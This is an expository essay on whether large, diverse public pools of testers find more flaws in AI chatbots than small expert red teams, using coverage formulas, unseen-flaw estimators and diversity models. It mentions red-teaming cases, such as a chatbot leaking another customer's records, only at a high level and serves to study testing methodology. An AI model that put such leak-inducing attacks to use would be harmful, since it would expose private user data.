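# Why a large, diverse and public pool of testers may find more flaws in AI systems than a small expert team

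## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developers can find and fix the flaws. With AI systems that produce text or images, this mostly means typing in requests and judging what comes back. Developers have usually given the job to an expert team, a small group of specialists they employ or contract. Since 2023, some researchers, nonprofit groups and public bodies have argued for giving part of it to the public, because they think many people of varied backgrounds will find flaws that a few specialists miss.

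Suppose a health insurer plans to release a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their policies and medicines. A security specialist spends two days on it and gets it to disclose another customer's claims history. A pharmacy assistant asks it in Tigrinya, which she speaks at home, how much of a common painkiller a child may take. The chatbot gives the adult dose, though it answers the same question correctly in English. Each tester would have missed the flaw the other found, because the specialist reads no Tigrinya and was looking for leaks, and the pharmacy assistant doesn't know how such systems handle records.

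She also asked what any customer might ask, and did nothing hostile. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report that draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues stress that a system can misbehave without anyone attacking it. One practitioner told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

### Size, diversity and openness

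The insurer's story supports using two testers who differ, but it doesn't yet support using a thousand or admitting anyone who wants to join. A system's tester pool is everyone who takes part in testing it, whether the developer hired them, invited them or let them in. The claim about public pools combines three properties that a pool can have separately. Size is the number of testers. Diversity is how much they differ in ways that affect what they try and what they notice, such as language, occupation or technical training. Openness concerns who may join, and a public exercise is a test that anyone who meets minimal conditions may enter.

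A pool of testers can be large, diverse or public without being the other two. If a company had four hundred of its own engineers test a chatbot, and all of them had taken the same training course, the pool would be large but closed to the public and not very diverse. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a real exercise, held at a security conference in October 2024, for which the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier event. The group was small and closed, but the organisers said it spanned a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. A start-up might open its test to anyone in the world, announce it on only one security forum, and get eleven entrants, all professional penetration testers (people whom companies pay to break into their computers). That pool would be public but neither large nor diverse.

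Organisers can open testing to the public, but the size and diversity of the pool depend on who takes part. The earlier event that Kennedy and colleagues describe was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers did not rely on open entry alone to produce a diverse group, and specifically invited applications from lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers.

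Advocates seldom treat the properties separately. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* reports that Austin Carson, who co-organised the first large public exercise in 2023, called for a "large, diverse community" of testers. AI Village, which runs AI events at the hacker convention DEF CON, emphasised numbers in 2025, when it claimed that a large crowd working together creatively can be better at finding problems than a few experts. Kennedy and colleagues list several criticisms of in-house teams, none of them about size: the teams know too much about the system they test, they favour the developer's own categories of harm, and their members are too much alike.

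If the benefit comes from diversity, a developer could get it by hiring a dozen well-chosen people. If it comes from size, the developer could pay a few hundred crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online for a fee) without holding a public event. Opening the testing to the public adds a further benefit only when it brings in people the organiser would not have thought to invite. That may well happen, because organisers can overlook relevant people. An auditor whom Singh and colleagues interviewed asked how anyone could know that a chosen set of experts covers all the issues worth worrying about.

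### What to count

Testing whether one pool finds more than another requires defining what to count. A distinct flaw is one underlying weakness, counted once no matter how many testers or requests reveal it. A failure mode is a kind of failure, such as leaking private data or giving false advice in one language, and may include several distinct flaws. Coverage is the share of a system's distinct flaws or failure modes that testing has revealed. The attack success rate, which developers often publish, is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, so it measures how easily a system breaks rather than coverage.

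One pool of testers can have a higher attack success rate than another but lower coverage. Suppose the insurer's chatbot has 40 distinct flaws. One pool makes 1,200 attempts and succeeds 1,000 times, always through the same flaw. Its attack success rate is 83%, but its coverage is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Another pool also makes 1,200 attempts and succeeds only 60 times, but those successes expose 12 different flaws. Its success rate is 5% and its coverage is 30%, so the insurer learns far more from it.

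Something like the lopsided case does occur. Singh and colleagues report that crowdworkers paid by the AI developer Anthropic to red-team a model sometimes settled on one template and tried many variations of it by hand, which raised their completion rate and earnings. A thousand successful attacks of that sort may expose only one flaw. AI Village, which organised the competitions at DEF CON, drew a similar lesson. It described its 2023 competition as a hunt for single examples of a model behaving poorly, and in 2024 it asked entrants for reports about flaws instead. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted the same move away from one-off prompts.

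In practice, nobody knows that the total is 40, so nobody can compute coverage directly. We can still compare two pools if they test the same system. The total is then the same for both, so the ratio of their distinct-flaw counts equals the ratio of their coverages (12 to 1 in the example).

It is harder to decide whether two failures share one cause. In ordinary software, two failures are the same bug if a single correction removes both. This test rarely works as cleanly for AI models. One governance expert told Singh and colleagues that the analogy with cybersecurity fails here because no patch is definitive. Any count of distinct flaws in a model therefore depends partly on the rule the counters use to group failures, and they should write that rule down before they see the results.

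### From open-source software to public red-teaming

The belief that a large pool of testers finds more flaws is older than chatbots. Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, tried to explain why Linux, an operating system built over the internet by several thousand part-time programmers around the world, worked so well. Its lead developer, Linus Torvalds, released new versions often, in the early days sometimes more than once a day, and relied on users to report what broke. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond summarised the lesson as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In his more guarded formal version, with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly characterise almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone, though not necessarily to the same person. Torvalds thought that finding a problem was the bigger challenge.

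Raymond gave two reasons for the maxim. The first is that debugging is easy to divide among many people, because testers must communicate with a coordinating developer but hardly at all with each other, so a new tester adds little management work. The second is that more users find more bugs because each of them stresses the program differently and approaches a fault with a different set of tools. This second reason is about diversity, although the maxim mentions only number. Raymond's testers were also a narrower group than the word "eyeballs" suggests. Anyone could contribute to Linux, but those who did had cared enough to use the software, learn how it worked and come up with a plausible fix.

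He compared the effect to the finding that the average opinion of many observers is more reliable than the opinion of one observer picked at random. The comparison is loose, because averaging helps by cancelling out individual errors, whereas a search for flaws succeeds as soon as one person finds the flaw, even if everyone else misses it.

Raymond's main evidence was that Linux had not collapsed under the weight of undiscovered bugs, as he thought such a complex system should have if the maxim were false. This evidence is suggestive but weak. He had no similar system, checked by a small paid team, to compare with Linux. He also credited Torvalds with "a sixth sense for avoiding bugs," which would explain some of Linux's success without the crowd.

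Software companies adopted the practice of releasing early and letting outsiders find the faults. Many came to offer bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. According to Singh and colleagues, programmes at Google and Facebook had helped make bounties standard practice by the early 2010s. Before that, most companies were more likely to threaten such people than to reward them. Bounties also gave outsiders a financial motive, whereas Raymond's volunteers had worked largely for satisfaction. The title of programmer Jeff Atwood's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* refers to this change.

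People began to apply the argument seriously to AI when AI Village (2023) announced a public red-teaming event at that year's DEF CON. Its founder, Sven Cattell, noted that companies had so far relied on specialised teams working mostly in private. He argued that the varied problems of language models would persist until more people knew how to test them, and that bug bounties and live hacking events could be adapted for this purpose.

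Chatbots suit Raymond's maxim better than Linux did in that anyone who can use one can try to break it, without reading code. Singh and colleagues also think the range of possible requests is too vast for any small in-house team to foresee every bad output. But the maxim suits chatbots less well when it comes to finding out why something failed, because Linux users could open the source code, while members of the public testing a commercial chatbot generally see only its answers.

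Practitioners disagree about who should do the testing. The governance expert who doubted the patch analogy also complained to Singh and colleagues that companies were recruiting people "off the street" with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results. An expert in auditing algorithms took nearly the opposite view, that specialists like herself are not representative of the people who will use these tools, and so not of how those people will use them. Much of this dispute depends on which failures each has in mind. A security specialist is the realistic tester for a break-in by a skilled attacker, while an ordinary customer is the realistic tester for bad advice given to ordinary customers.

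### Finding more flaws and having a say

The argument so far has been about detection, meaning whether a public pool finds more flaws. People often combine it with a second argument, about participation, that the public is entitled to a say in what counts as harm whether or not it is good at finding flaws.

Singh and colleagues make the participation argument at length. It matters little for failures such as leaking private records, which nearly everyone agrees a chatbot should not do. It matters more when people disagree about the standard itself, such as what it would mean for a chatbot to represent opposing political views fairly. An industry practitioner who had helped run a public competition told the researchers that "we cannot really define for other people what is safe." Another objected to giving crowdworkers a ready-made definition of harm, because it replaces their values with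 those of someone far away. Singh and colleagues go further, objecting that public events let people judge systems that companies have already built but give them no part in shaping systems still in development.

Evidence for one argument does not establish the other. If a careful trial showed that ten specialists found everything that two thousand members of the public found, and more, the detection argument would fail for that system, but the public's claim to help decide what counts as harm would be unaffected. Even if everyone accepted that claim, it would not follow that a public exercise is a good way to find security holes.

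The arguments overlap on the definition of a flaw, because anyone who counts flaws takes some position on who gets to define them. If judges accept only failures on the developer's list, a problem that only the affected community recognises won't count, and a public pool will look less productive than it was. A loose definition can instead inflate the pool's count with differences of taste.

### The ideal comparison

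A fair test of the detection argument would give a public pool and an expert team the same budget and the same access to one system, which the organiser would keep unchanged throughout. The budget would have to cover wages, prizes, recruitment and checking submissions. Otherwise, the comparison would leave out the thousands of hours spent sorting the public pool's reports. Judges who do not know which group sent each report would then reject invalid reports, merge duplicates and grade each distinct flaw by severity.

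Both groups should also receive the same instructions, which can affect what they find. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that testers who have a list of known risks tend to fall back on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look elsewhere. A long list would therefore reduce any advantage a varied pool has in finding unlisted problems.

The result can also depend on how much weight severe flaws get. Suppose that the experts find 12 flaws, 4 of them severe, and the public pool finds 30, of which 1 is severe. The public pool wins on a plain count. If a severe flaw counts as 5 minor ones, it still wins by 34 points to 28, but if a severe flaw counts as 10, the experts win by 48 to 39. The two groups tie at a weight of 7, and no fact about the testers determines whether the weight should be higher or lower than that. The organiser should fix the weights in advance and publish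 the plain counts next to the weighted ones. Listing the flaws that only one group found would also help, since a developer who can afford both groups mainly wants to know what the second would add.

By this standard, the open exercise with 457 participants cannot settle the question, because Kennedy and colleagues describe no expert team testing the same models on the same budget. Even if a public pool clearly found more flaws than an expert team, the result would not show whether size, diversity or openness was responsible. Separating the three completely would take eight groups, one for each combination of having and lacking them. A smaller design would add one group to the original two, made up of invited testers who are as varied as the public pool but no more numerous than the expert team. If this group found nearly as many flaws as the public pool, most of the pool's advantage would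 have come from diversity, and the developer could have gained it with a small, invited group.

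## How the number of testers affects what is found

Suppose for now that testers differ only by luck. They come from the same population, and each works alone on the same chatbot for one session. The benefit of a larger pool then depends on how hard the flaws are to find.

### The coverage formula

If a randomly chosen tester finds a flaw with probability p, then n testers working independently all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.03, ten testers have a 26% chance of finding the flaw, and a hundred have a 95% chance.

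A real system has many flaws, each with its own probability pᵢ. Adding up the chances gives the number of distinct flaws that n testers can expect to find:

expected distinct flaws = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Dividing this by the total number of flaws gives the expected coverage. The formula holds even if some flaws tend to be found together, because the expected number found is the sum of each flaw's chance of being found, whether or not those chances are related. But it assumes that testers don't affect each other.

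In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 flaws, and each tester costs $200. A single tester has a 30% chance of finding each of the 20 easy flaws, a 3% chance of finding each of the 30 moderate ones, and a 0.1% chance of finding each of the 50 rare ones.

| Testers | Easy flaws found | Moderate flaws found | Rare flaws found | Total found | Cost per flaw added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
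| 10 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 27.8 | about $70 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 4.8 | 53.3 | about $700 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 81.6 | about $6,400 |

The first ten testers find nearly all the easy flaws. Going from ten testers to a hundred adds about 26 flaws, most of them moderate. Going from a hundred to a thousand adds about 28, and 27 of those are rare. Each step adds roughly the same number of flaws but multiplies the total cost by ten, from $2,000 to $20,000 to $200,000.

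Whether the last step is worth $180,000 depends on how many people will use the chatbot and how much the rare flaws could harm them. If a million customers each use the chatbot about as much as a tester does, around a thousand of them will run into a flaw that one tester in a thousand finds.

### The chance of including the right person

A 0.001 probability that a tester finds a flaw in one session can describe two different situations. Every tester might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, or only one person in 200 might be able to find it, with a 1 in 5 chance per session, because it appears only in answers about an unusual metabolic disease. If 500 people work one session each, both cases give a 39% chance that somebody finds the flaw.

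The cases give different results if the developer buys the same 500 sessions from ten people, at 50 sessions each. If everyone has the same small chance of finding the flaw in each session, the chance that someone finds it is still 39%. If only one person in 200 can find it, the ten include such a person only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰), and extra sessions from people who cannot recognise a wrong answer don't make up for this. A pool of 500 includes at least one person who can find the flaw about 92% of the time, although that person may still miss it in a single session.

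A large pool of testers makes sense only for gaps that the developer has not foreseen, because if the developer knows that it needs a specialist in metabolic disease, hiring one would cost far less than hiring 500 strangers. If there were 50 flaws, and finding each took a different kind of person who makes up one in 200 of the population, a pool of ten would include the right person for two or three flaws on average, and a pool of 500 for about 46. Both figures assume that testers are drawn at random from a population that contains such people, which would not be the case if they were all recruited through a single security forum.

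### Why progress slows but rarely stops

In the table, each tenfold increase in testers reveals about as many new flaws as the one before. The numbers are made up, but large software systems show a similar pattern, which Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) set out to explain in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*.

The chance that a single defect survives t random tests falls exponentially with t, since (1 − p)ᵗ in the coverage formula is close to e⁻ᵖᵗ when p is small. An engineer named Adams reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the chance of a whole system failing on the next test fell more slowly, in proportion to 1/t. Ten times as much testing cut the failure rate to a tenth. By this rule, software that should run 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

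Brady and colleagues show that the slow decline is the sum of many exponential ones. Testers remove the easy defects quickly, and later failures come from harder defects, which take longer to remove. The invented example also follows this pattern, since the 11th tester can expect to find 0.88 new flaws and the 101st only 0.088. A steady 1/t decline over a wide range implies that the number of defects removed grows with the logarithm of t, so each tenfold increase in testing removes about the same number of defects.

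Brady and colleagues also argue that it matters who does the testing, because real tests are not random. People concentrate on a program's expected uses or on what they know. As a tester works on one part of the program, failures there become rare, but the tester learns almost nothing about how the program will behave for a customer who uses another part. They report from experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and that a new tester who then takes over often finds important bugs quite quickly. They conclude that different testers should work in parallel rather than one after another.

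They call one of their results a version of Murphy's law, the saying that whatever can go wrong will. Testing removes only the smallest number of bugs needed to pass the tests, so the bugs outside the testers' focus all remain and can appear when people use the program differently. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, interpret the theory to mean that each tester is a new environment for the software, with skills and a mindset that can expose bugs others miss. In their data from the bug bounty platform HackerOne, the number of bugs found rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers.

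The theory's 1/t decline is based on measurements of many commercial products, but its claim about the new tester comes from a mathematical argument and the experience of three people. Because a thousand testers with the same blind spots amount to one environment, that claim supports a larger pool only to the extent that newcomers try different things.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes a similar law for language models, in which the number of distinct recurring failure modes within one field of use grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If so, a developer would need ever larger batches of failures to find each new mode. The paper presents this as an empirical assumption and states that nobody has yet tested it directly by taking samples of increasing size from one system's failures and counting the modes in each.

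### The rule that five users are enough

Designers of websites and office software often follow the rule that five people are enough for a usability test, in which researchers watch people use a product and note where they get stuck. This rule seems to make large pools of testers pointless. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), the source of the rule, fitted a simplified coverage formula to 11 studies of products such as word processors and telephone banking. Researchers observed users in five of the studies, and evaluators inspected the interface against established principles in the other six.

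They simplified the model by replacing the separate probabilities with one average rate, λ. If there are N problems in total, i users are expected to find N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ) of them. The curve fitted the data closely, and λ averaged 0.31 across the studies. Nielsen (2000) used this average in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*. At a rate of 0.31, five users find about 85% of the problems, and he thought the designer should fix those before testing again. He thought a budget for 15 users was better spent on three tests of five, with a redesign after each. He estimated that finding all the problems would take at least 15 users. He also warned that the formula holds only for comparable users, and that a site for both children and parents needs testers from each group.

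The rule is not a universal number, because λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 in the original studies. Five users would find 47% of the problems at the lowest value and 99% at the highest. The lowest value came from a suite of office programs, in which 15 users found 145 problems, 76 of which were each found by only one user. If each user had had the same 12% chance of finding every problem, only about 50 problems would have been found by a single user. The excess suggests that many problems were much harder to find than the average.

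Ignoring such differences makes testing look more complete than it is. In the 100-flaw example, the average probability is 0.0695. A model that gives every flaw this probability predicts that ten testers will find 51 flaws and a hundred will find practically all of them. The correct expected numbers are 28 and 53. The error is always an overestimate, because easy flaws raise the average but finding them again adds nothing to the count.

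Using the average also distorts decisions about how many testers to pay for. Nielsen and Landauer calculated how many test users a project should hire before the next user's cost exceeds the expected value of the problems she would find. They arrived at 15 users for a medium-large project, where a user cost $1,000 and finding a problem was worth $15,000, and only 20 for a very large one, where a user cost $2,000 and a problem was worth $200,000. The number rises so little because their model has no large group of rare problems that would take many more users to find. With the 100 unequal flaws in the example, the same costs and values justify about 120 testers for the first project and about 1,600 for the second.

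Later tests with more users found that five could be far too few. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. The coverage formula gives an average over many possible pools, but a developer has only one pool, which may find far fewer problems than average. A larger pool makes such a shortfall less likely and also raises the average.

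Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough* describes a test in which 18 people bought CDs from an online music shop. Her team expected the first eight to reveal about 85% of the obstacles, but the first five revealed only 35%, and later users kept meeting serious new ones. The 18 users found 247 obstacles. The team estimated that the site had more than 600 and that finding them all would take about 90 tests. Perfetti attributes the difference from earlier studies to the freedom of the task, since no two shoppers looked for the same product or approached the site in the same way. The estimate is rough and covers only one site, but a chatbot leaves its users even freer than a shop does, so anyone planning to test one should expect that any one tester will probably miss a given flaw and that new flaws will keep turning up after many tests.

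### Estimating what remains unfound

In the invented example the total number of flaws is known, but the developer of a real chatbot has only the testers' reports. How often the reports repeat gives some idea of how many flaws remain unfound. If nearly every new report repeats a flaw that several people have already reported, the testers have probably found most of what they are able to find. If most flaws have been reported only once, many more probably remain.

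The Good-Turing estimate, developed by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It equals the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) traces the method to Turing's work on the Enigma codes during the Second World War and applies it to software, borrowing from ecologists who estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they catch.

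Say a public exercise yields 200 valid reports of 60 distinct flaws, 30 of which are reported only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is 30/200, or 15%. The share of flaws still unfound may be higher than that. Unfound flaws are mostly hard to find, so many can remain even when few new reports would reveal one.

Ecologists estimate the number of unseen kinds with a formula called Chao1, ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂), where n is the number of observations, f₁ the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Here it gives about 45 unseen flaws, for a total of 105 and a coverage of 57%.

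Böhme tried both estimates on a fuzzer, a program that feeds many semi-random inputs to other software. He counted the distinct paths that the inputs took through an image-reading library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The estimated coverage was 77.6%, which implies a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408, so the early estimate was probably about 18% too high. It was still more useful than the raw count, which didn't show whether to continue testing.

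Human testers produce far fewer observations, so estimates based on their reports are less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on the error of the Good-Turing estimate. With 200 independent reports, the bound at 95% confidence is 36 percentage points either way, so the true value behind the 15% estimate above could in principle be anywhere from zero to 51%. With 10,000 reports, the bound falls to about five points. The error is usually smaller than these worst-case limits, but an organiser with a few hundred reports should not treat the estimate as exact.

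Another method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. To estimate the number of flaws in a system, two groups test it separately. If the first group finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 6 are common to both, then the second group found 30% of the first group's flaws. Assuming it also found 30% of all flaws, the total is 15/0.3 = 50. Together the groups have found 29, so 21 remain.

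The weak assumption is that the second group is as likely to find a flaw the first group missed as one it found. When some flaws are harder to find than others, both groups find the easy ones, so their findings overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. In the 100-flaw example, two groups of ten testers would each find about 28 flaws, and about 21 of these would be the same. The estimated total would then be 37. The groups would have found 35 flaws between them, so they would conclude that two remained when there were 65.

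Copying also lowers the estimates. If half of the 30 people who found something unique in the 200-report exercise had each told a friend, who sent it in too, there would be 215 reports of the same 60 flaws, but only 15 flaws would appear once and 25 would appear twice. The estimated chance of finding something new would fall from 15% to 7%, and the estimated number of unfound flaws from 45 to between four and five, although nobody had found anything more. If testers instead don't report flaws they know others have reported, perhaps because the organiser pays only the first reporter, single reports become too common and the estimates too high.

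An estimate also covers only the flaws that the testers can reach. Böhme compares this to a net that does not trap species smaller than its mesh. Testers who write only in English might find almost every flaw that English speakers can find, which would bring their Good-Turing figure close to zero, but that figure would not apply to the chatbot's answers in Tigrinya.

A developer who checks the estimated chance of an unseen failure every evening, and stops testing the first time it looks low, will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on that chance that stays valid however often the developer checks. The method also allows for sessions that reveal several failure modes at once, and uses an AI model to group failures by how a developer would mitigate them. The result still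 depends on that grouping, because splitting one flaw into five makes the testing look less complete, and merging five into one has the opposite effect.

### Where the assumptions fail

Testers are seldom fully independent. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a way of steering human red-teamers, points out that people left to explore freely tend to try familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, so adding attacks is expensive and does not guarantee coverage. If a thousand testers form a hundred groups of ten, and everyone in a group tries only what its leader tries, they will find 53 flaws, as a hundred testers would, rather than 82. Even in the usability studies, where people mostly worked separately, Nielsen and Landauer saw signs of a small correlation between the problems that different people found. Contact between testers can also help, when one person completes what another only half noticed.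 The formula leaves out both this benefit and the loss from testers not being independent.

Testers' effort varies as much as their luck. If a thousand people sign up and 900 leave after a minute, the row for a hundred testers is the better guide, so organisers should count sessions or hours rather than enrolments. Skill matters too. In one of the studies that Nielsen and Landauer analysed, three groups evaluated the same telephone banking system. The average non-specialist found 22% of the problems, the average usability specialist 41%, and the average usability specialist who also knew telephone systems 60%. On the fitted rates, four non-specialists would find about the same share as one specialist with both skills. But the curve for non-specialists levelled off at an estimated 12 problems, against 16 for each group of specialists. With so few problems, this difference may be due to chance,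 or there may have been some problems that non-specialists could not find, however many of them took part.

The set of flaws can change if the developer makes repairs during the test. Nielsen warned that a redesign may fail to fix the old problem or may add a new one, and Brady and colleagues note that some models of software testing allow for imperfect repairs by counting each as 85% of a removal. Chatbots, unlike most office software, can also answer the same question differently each time. If the right question produces a fault in one answer in 20, asking it 20 times instead of once raises the chance of seeing the fault from 5% to 64%. Software can repeat the question, so the need for repetition is a poor reason to recruit more people.

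Finally, testers learn as they go. Böhme's fuzzer adjusts its inputs based on what it has found, and ten minutes into one run it had reached 70.5% of the program's code. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. Discoveries in a public exercise may jump in the same way when someone publishes a new technique and hundreds of others try it. The developer can also cause a jump by updating the model or tightening a filter during the exercise, and reports from before and after the change then describe different systems. Organisers can account for such changes by recording the model version with every report and estimating the unfound flaws separately for each version, although each estimate then rests on fewer reports.

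## Why differences between testers can matter more than numbers or skill

In the coverage formula, each flaw has its own probability of being found, but that probability is the same for every tester. Real testers differ in what they can find, so the same extra person may help one pool a lot but not help another at all.

### What a shared background costs

A chatbot might give the wrong date for a religious fast, which only people who keep the fast would notice. Suppose people of that background find the flaw with probability 0.2 in a session, and people of another background never find it. The two backgrounds are equally common, and the developer doesn't know which one matters, or even that the flaw exists.

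Suppose testers come equally from two backgrounds, and only testers from one of them can find a particular flaw, each with an independent 20% chance. If the developer recruits ten testers through a single employer or club, who all share a background, there is an even chance that they can find the flaw. If they can, the pool finds it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the overall chance is 45%. If the developer instead draws each tester at random from both backgrounds, each tester's average chance is 10%, the same as before, but the pool finds the flaw with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

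The gap grows with the size of the pool. A single tester from either pool has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. With 50 testers, the mixed pool is almost certain to find it, while the pool with one background has a 50% chance.

A developer who knew which background mattered could hire ten people who had it and have an 89% chance of finding the flaw. But a system has many flaws, and different people notice different ones. If it had 100 flaws like this one, with 50 visible only to each group, ten testers of one background would find about 45 and could never find more than 50. Five testers from each group would find about 67.

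The general result is Jensen's inequality, which concerns averages of curved functions. Let P be the probability that a tester finds a given flaw, which varies with the tester's background. If n testers all share one randomly chosen background, the chance that they all miss the flaw is the average of (1 − P)ⁿ over the backgrounds. If each tester's background is drawn separately, the chance is (1 − the average of P)ⁿ. With two or more testers, the curve (1 − p)ⁿ bends upwards, and the average height of such a curve is never below its height at the average point:

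E[(1 − P)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[P])ⁿ

Here E means the average over backgrounds. In the example, the left side is 55% and the right side is 35%. They are equal only if background makes no difference. The two sides differ because testers with the same strength partly duplicate each other. The first person in a pool who can spot the wrong date adds a lot, but the tenth adds little.

### Using two methods or one method twice

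Software engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether to repeat one way of looking for faults or to combine two. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when combining is better. Let θ_A(i) be the probability that method A misses fault i. Averaged over all faults, the share that remains is:

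after using A twice: E[θ_A²] = (E[θ_A])² + Var(θ_A)

after using A and B once each: E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance, Var, is positive whenever some faults are harder for A to find than others. A method that misses half the faults on its first use will therefore leave more than a quarter after its second, because the faults that remain tend to be the ones it is bad at finding. This is Jensen's inequality again, with the average taken over faults instead of backgrounds. The covariance, Cov, is negative when the faults that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Using both methods then leaves a smaller share of the faults than the product of their separate miss rates.

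Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if using method A twice would leave as many faults as using method B twice, using each once leaves fewer, unless A and B have the same miss rate on every fault. When several methods are equally good in this sense, the best plan is to divide the effort among them as evenly as possible.

They illustrated the model with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers gave computer science students the same basic instruction in signalling, then trained half to check code by reading it and half to test what the program did. Each student examined two programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds that signalling contractors had made. The analysis covered 27 code checkers and 36 functional testers.

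In the second program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the functional testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and only 28% of the functional testers missed another. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would miss 25.3% of the faults, two functional testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. Although checkers did better on average, adding a functional tester to a checker helped more than adding a second checker. In the first program, the two methods tended slightly to miss the same faults, but the mixed pair still did best, missing 19.9% compared with 23.5% for two checkers.

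Combining methods isn't always better than repeating one. Littlewood and colleagues considered a hypothetical program with more of the faults that functional testers find easily, and estimated that two functional testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. The estimate probably makes repetition look better than it is, because it uses average miss rates for two broad classes of fault and ignores the variation within each class. On the real programs, the same shortcut gave a miss rate of 24.5% for two functional testers, while the full data gave 30.6%. Still, adding a sufficiently weak second method can be a worse use of time than repeating a strong one.

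The experiment used only 16 planted faults and student testers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to industry. It is still relevant to tester pools because the students had much in common, and the differences that mattered came from what the researchers had trained them to do. An organiser can therefore create some diversity among similar testers by giving them different tasks.

### Experts, a crowd and a mixed team

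The same reasoning applies to a choice between experts and a crowd. In this invented example, a chatbot has 60 technical flaws, such as ways to make it disclose records, and 40 cultural flaws, such as bad advice that only members of one community would recognise as bad. An expert finds each technical flaw with probability 0.5 and never finds a cultural one. An ordinary member of the public finds each technical flaw with probability 0.01 and also never finds a cultural one. A member of the relevant community finds each technical flaw with probability 0.01 and each cultural flaw with probability 0.1.

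| Tester pool | Technical flaws found | Cultural flaws found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| 200 members of the public, none from the community | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| 200 members of the public, 20 of them from the community | 52 | 35 | 87 |
| 5 experts and 10 people from the community | 58 | 26 | 84 |

The uniform crowd has 40 times as many people as the expert team but finds fewer flaws. Adding more people of the same sort could never bring its total above 60. Replacing 20 of its members with people from the community adds 35 flaws. Hiring five more experts would add fewer than two flaws to the expert team's total, because the first five have found nearly everything that experts can find.

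The mixed team of 15 comes within three flaws of the mixed crowd of 200. If an expert costs $2,000 and any other tester $200, the team costs $12,000 and the crowd $40,000, not counting recruitment and checking reports. Another $2,000 would pay for ten more people from the community and bring the team's total to about 94 flaws, well above the crowd's.

The result depends on who takes part. If only two of the 200 entrants came from the community, the crowd would find about 60 flaws, hardly more than the five experts. The result also depends on one community being able to find all 40 cultural flaws. If there were instead ten communities that could each find only four of them, five experts and one person from each community would find about 62 flaws instead of 84. A crowd with 20 people from each community would still find 87. A small mixed team therefore works well only when a few kinds of people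 can cover most of the gaps and the developer knows who they are.

Assuming the experts can't find any cultural flaws exaggerates the contrast only slightly. If each expert had a 2% chance of finding each of these flaws, the five of them would find about four.

### The Hong-Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004) make a stronger claim for diversity in a well-known paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem, and all of them score between 60% and 90%. The organisation could hire 20 of the highest scorers or 20 applicants picked at random. They set out conditions under which the random group does better.

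In their model, X is a finite set of possible solutions. A function V gives each solution a value, and a single best solution, x\*, has the value 1. A problem solver is a rule φ that starts from any solution x, searches for a better one in its own way, and stops at φ(x). Its ability is the average value of its stopping points over all starting points. Members of a group can take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck, until they reach a solution that none of them can improve.

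The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- No solver ever makes things worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and searching again from its own stopping point gets it no further, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- The problem is difficult. Every solver fails to reach x\* from at least one starting point.
- The solvers are diverse. For every solution other than x\*, at least one solver can move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average than all the others.

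An organiser draws N₁ solvers at random from the available types, with repeats allowed. Separately, the organiser draws a larger number, N, in the same way and keeps the best N₁. Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are values of N₁ and N for which the random group beats the group of individually best solvers.

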